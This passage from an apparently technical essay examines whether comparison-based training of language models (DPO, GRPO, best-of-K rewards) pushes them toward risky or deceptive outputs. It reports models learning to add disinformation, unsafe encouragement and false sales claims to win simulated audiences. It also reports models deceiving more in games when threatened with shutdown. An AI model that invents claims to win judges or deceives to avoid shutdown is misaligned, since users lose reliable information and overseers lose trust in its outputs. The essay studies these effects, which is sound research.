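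The audience's tastes are a more likely cause. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The trained models' average gains in win rate were mostly larger than before, but the harmful content changed. Disinformation in campaign statements, which rose by an average of 25% with the first audience, did not rise on average with the second. Encouragement of unsafe behavior rose by 22% with the first audience but fell by 6% with the second. Populist language and misleading sales claims increased with both. The contest's rules were the same both times, so rivalry alone cannot explain the difference, though chance may account for part of it.

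El and Zou report no control experiment in which each simulated person rated one text at a time. If false claims had increased just as much in such a control, comparison would not be the cause. Without that control, a tournament mechanism is only one possible cause. El and Zou also suggest that real people might punish invented claims more than simulated people do, because real people know more about the world.

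El and Zou tested one model's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. This figure is probably less precise than it looks, because El and Zou treated every choice as independent, but the choices came from 38 people judging 49 pairs of pitches. The test also does not show whether people liked the false claims or some other feature of the writing.

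Telling a model that it can win or lose seems to have little effect alone. *Lying to Win* (2026) describes games in which language models had an opportunity to deceive. Defining what counted as losing raised the rate of deception from zero to 1.28% in Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.32% in Qwen-3-235B, and did not change it in GPT-4o. A threat of shutdown raised the rate to 27% in Gemini and 42% in Qwen. The models received instructions but no additional training, so the result does not show what training them to win would do.

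### When DPO lowers both probabilities

DPO sometimes makes the preferred response in a stored pair less likely, though it is supposed to make it more likely. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) defines likelihood displacement as a case in which the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, but its own probability falls. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency for the probabilities of both responses to approach zero. In an experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the probability of the preferred response rose slightly and then fell, while that of the rejected response fell throughout.

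This happens because the DPO loss depends only on how far the preferred response has gained on the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The two responses are not damaging each other as rivals in a contest might. Suppose both start with a probability of 10%. If the preferred response rises to 50% and the other stays at 10%, the ratio between them becomes 5. If they fall to 5% and 1%, the ratio is also 5 and the loss is the same, but 14 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that nobody compared.

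The loss permits this outcome, and shared parameters can bring it about. Let s_w and s_l be the directions in which the parameters must move to make the preferred and the rejected response more likely. A DPO step follows s_w − s_l, so a small step of size η changes the two log-probabilities by about

preferred: η · (|s_w|² − s_w · s_l)

rejected: η · (s_w · s_l − |s_l|²)

The gap between the two responses' log-probabilities always widens, by η · |s_w − s_l|². But if s_w and s_l point in similar directions and s_l is longer, the preferred response also becomes less likely. For example, if s_w has length 1, s_l has length 2 and s_w · s_l is 1.6, the preferred response's log-probability falls by 0.6η and the rejected response's falls by 2.4η. If training could adjust each response's probability separately, the preferred response's probability would always rise.

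Experiments support the role of similarity. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single training step can also raise the probability of paraphrases of the preferred response, while the probability of unrelated responses hardly changes. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that displacement comes from pairs whose two responses the model represents in similar ways, and that the lost probability can move to responses with the opposite meaning. In one case, training a model to refuse unsafe requests made it less likely to refuse them, and removing the most similar pairs prevented this. Rivalry would not explain why removing those pairs works, since dissimilar pairs also have a winner and a loser.

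Sabotage also requires someone to benefit from it, and no one benefits from displacement in DPO. The judge's choice is fixed before training begins, and the preferred response is sometimes the one that loses probability. Displacement and the longer moral arguments both arose under methods that score only differences between responses, so a change that affects every response equally isn't penalized.

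### Confident forecasts

Forecasting provides the clearest evidence that comparison can encourage risk. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studied models that learn to predict outcomes governed partly by chance. Ordinary GRPO made their stated probabilities too extreme. Without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, the predictions were well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance, for example, happened about 70% of the time.

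To see why the division matters, suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the penalty for a forecast is its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

| Forecast | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it does not | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |

The honest forecast of 80% has a lower average penalty than the more extreme forecast of 90%. But 90% does better whenever the event happens, so it wins four comparisons out of five. In a group of two, GRPO that divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards is a rank-order tournament that ignores the margin, so training favors 90% over 80%, and likewise 95% over 90%. Without the division, the large loss in the fifth comparison outweighs the four small gains. In larger groups the margin still has some effect, but the division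 gives the rare bad outcome too little weight.

The 90% forecast is also riskier in the economists' sense, because its penalties are further apart. The researchers changed only how scores become advantages, so the experiment isolates a tournament-like mechanism, but it doesn't show that every use of GRPO leads to overconfidence. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events and also omits the division, proves that the distortion disappears only if the scores in a group are equally spread under every possible outcome. Otherwise the division may make forecasts more or less extreme, or move probability from one outcome to another.

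These models learned from real outcomes, whereas preference training relies on a judge who may not know the answer. The evidence on whether preference training encourages confident guessing is less clear. In De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' experiment, the model gave far less indirect advice after training, but it also described ambiguous dilemmas as ambiguous slightly more often (19.1% of cases, up from 16.0%). The judge rewarded firm language directly, so this result does not test the theory of risk-taking.

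### Best-of-K rewards and the loss of variety

Rewards for the best of several responses should encourage risk-taking more than a win rate does. Gao and colleagues studied related rewards by calculating where training would end, without training a model. One of these rewards gives credit only for valid answers that no other response in the group repeats. With two responses per group, GRPO reached 3% of the attainable total, while an update without a group baseline reached all of it. With eight responses, both reached only 40%, so rivalry explains the shortfall in small groups but not in large ones. Another reward gives credit for each distinct correct answer and splits that credit among the responses that give the answer. Under this reward, GRPO reached 61% of the total with two responses and all of it with four or more.

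These calculations concern coverage, because the value of each answer is known in advance. The policy never has to choose between a safe answer and an uncertain one with the same average score, so the calculations cannot show whether best-of-K rewards make a model favor the uncertain one.

For a similar reason, the loss of variety under GRPO does not contradict the prediction that rank rewards encourage risk, since variety and risk differ. In the survey experiment, the share of people giving each answer was fixed, so a policy that always gave the majority answer had become repetitive but not cautious. NoveltyBench counts distinct answers and does not measure how uncertain their scores are.

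Diversity and risk can even move in opposite directions. Suppose a model forecasts events that each have an 80% chance of happening. Before training, its forecasts range from 70% to 90%, and afterwards they are all 99%. The forecasts no longer vary, but each now has a penalty of 0.0001 if the event happens and 0.98 if it doesn't, which is a wider gap between the two possible penalties than any earlier forecast had.
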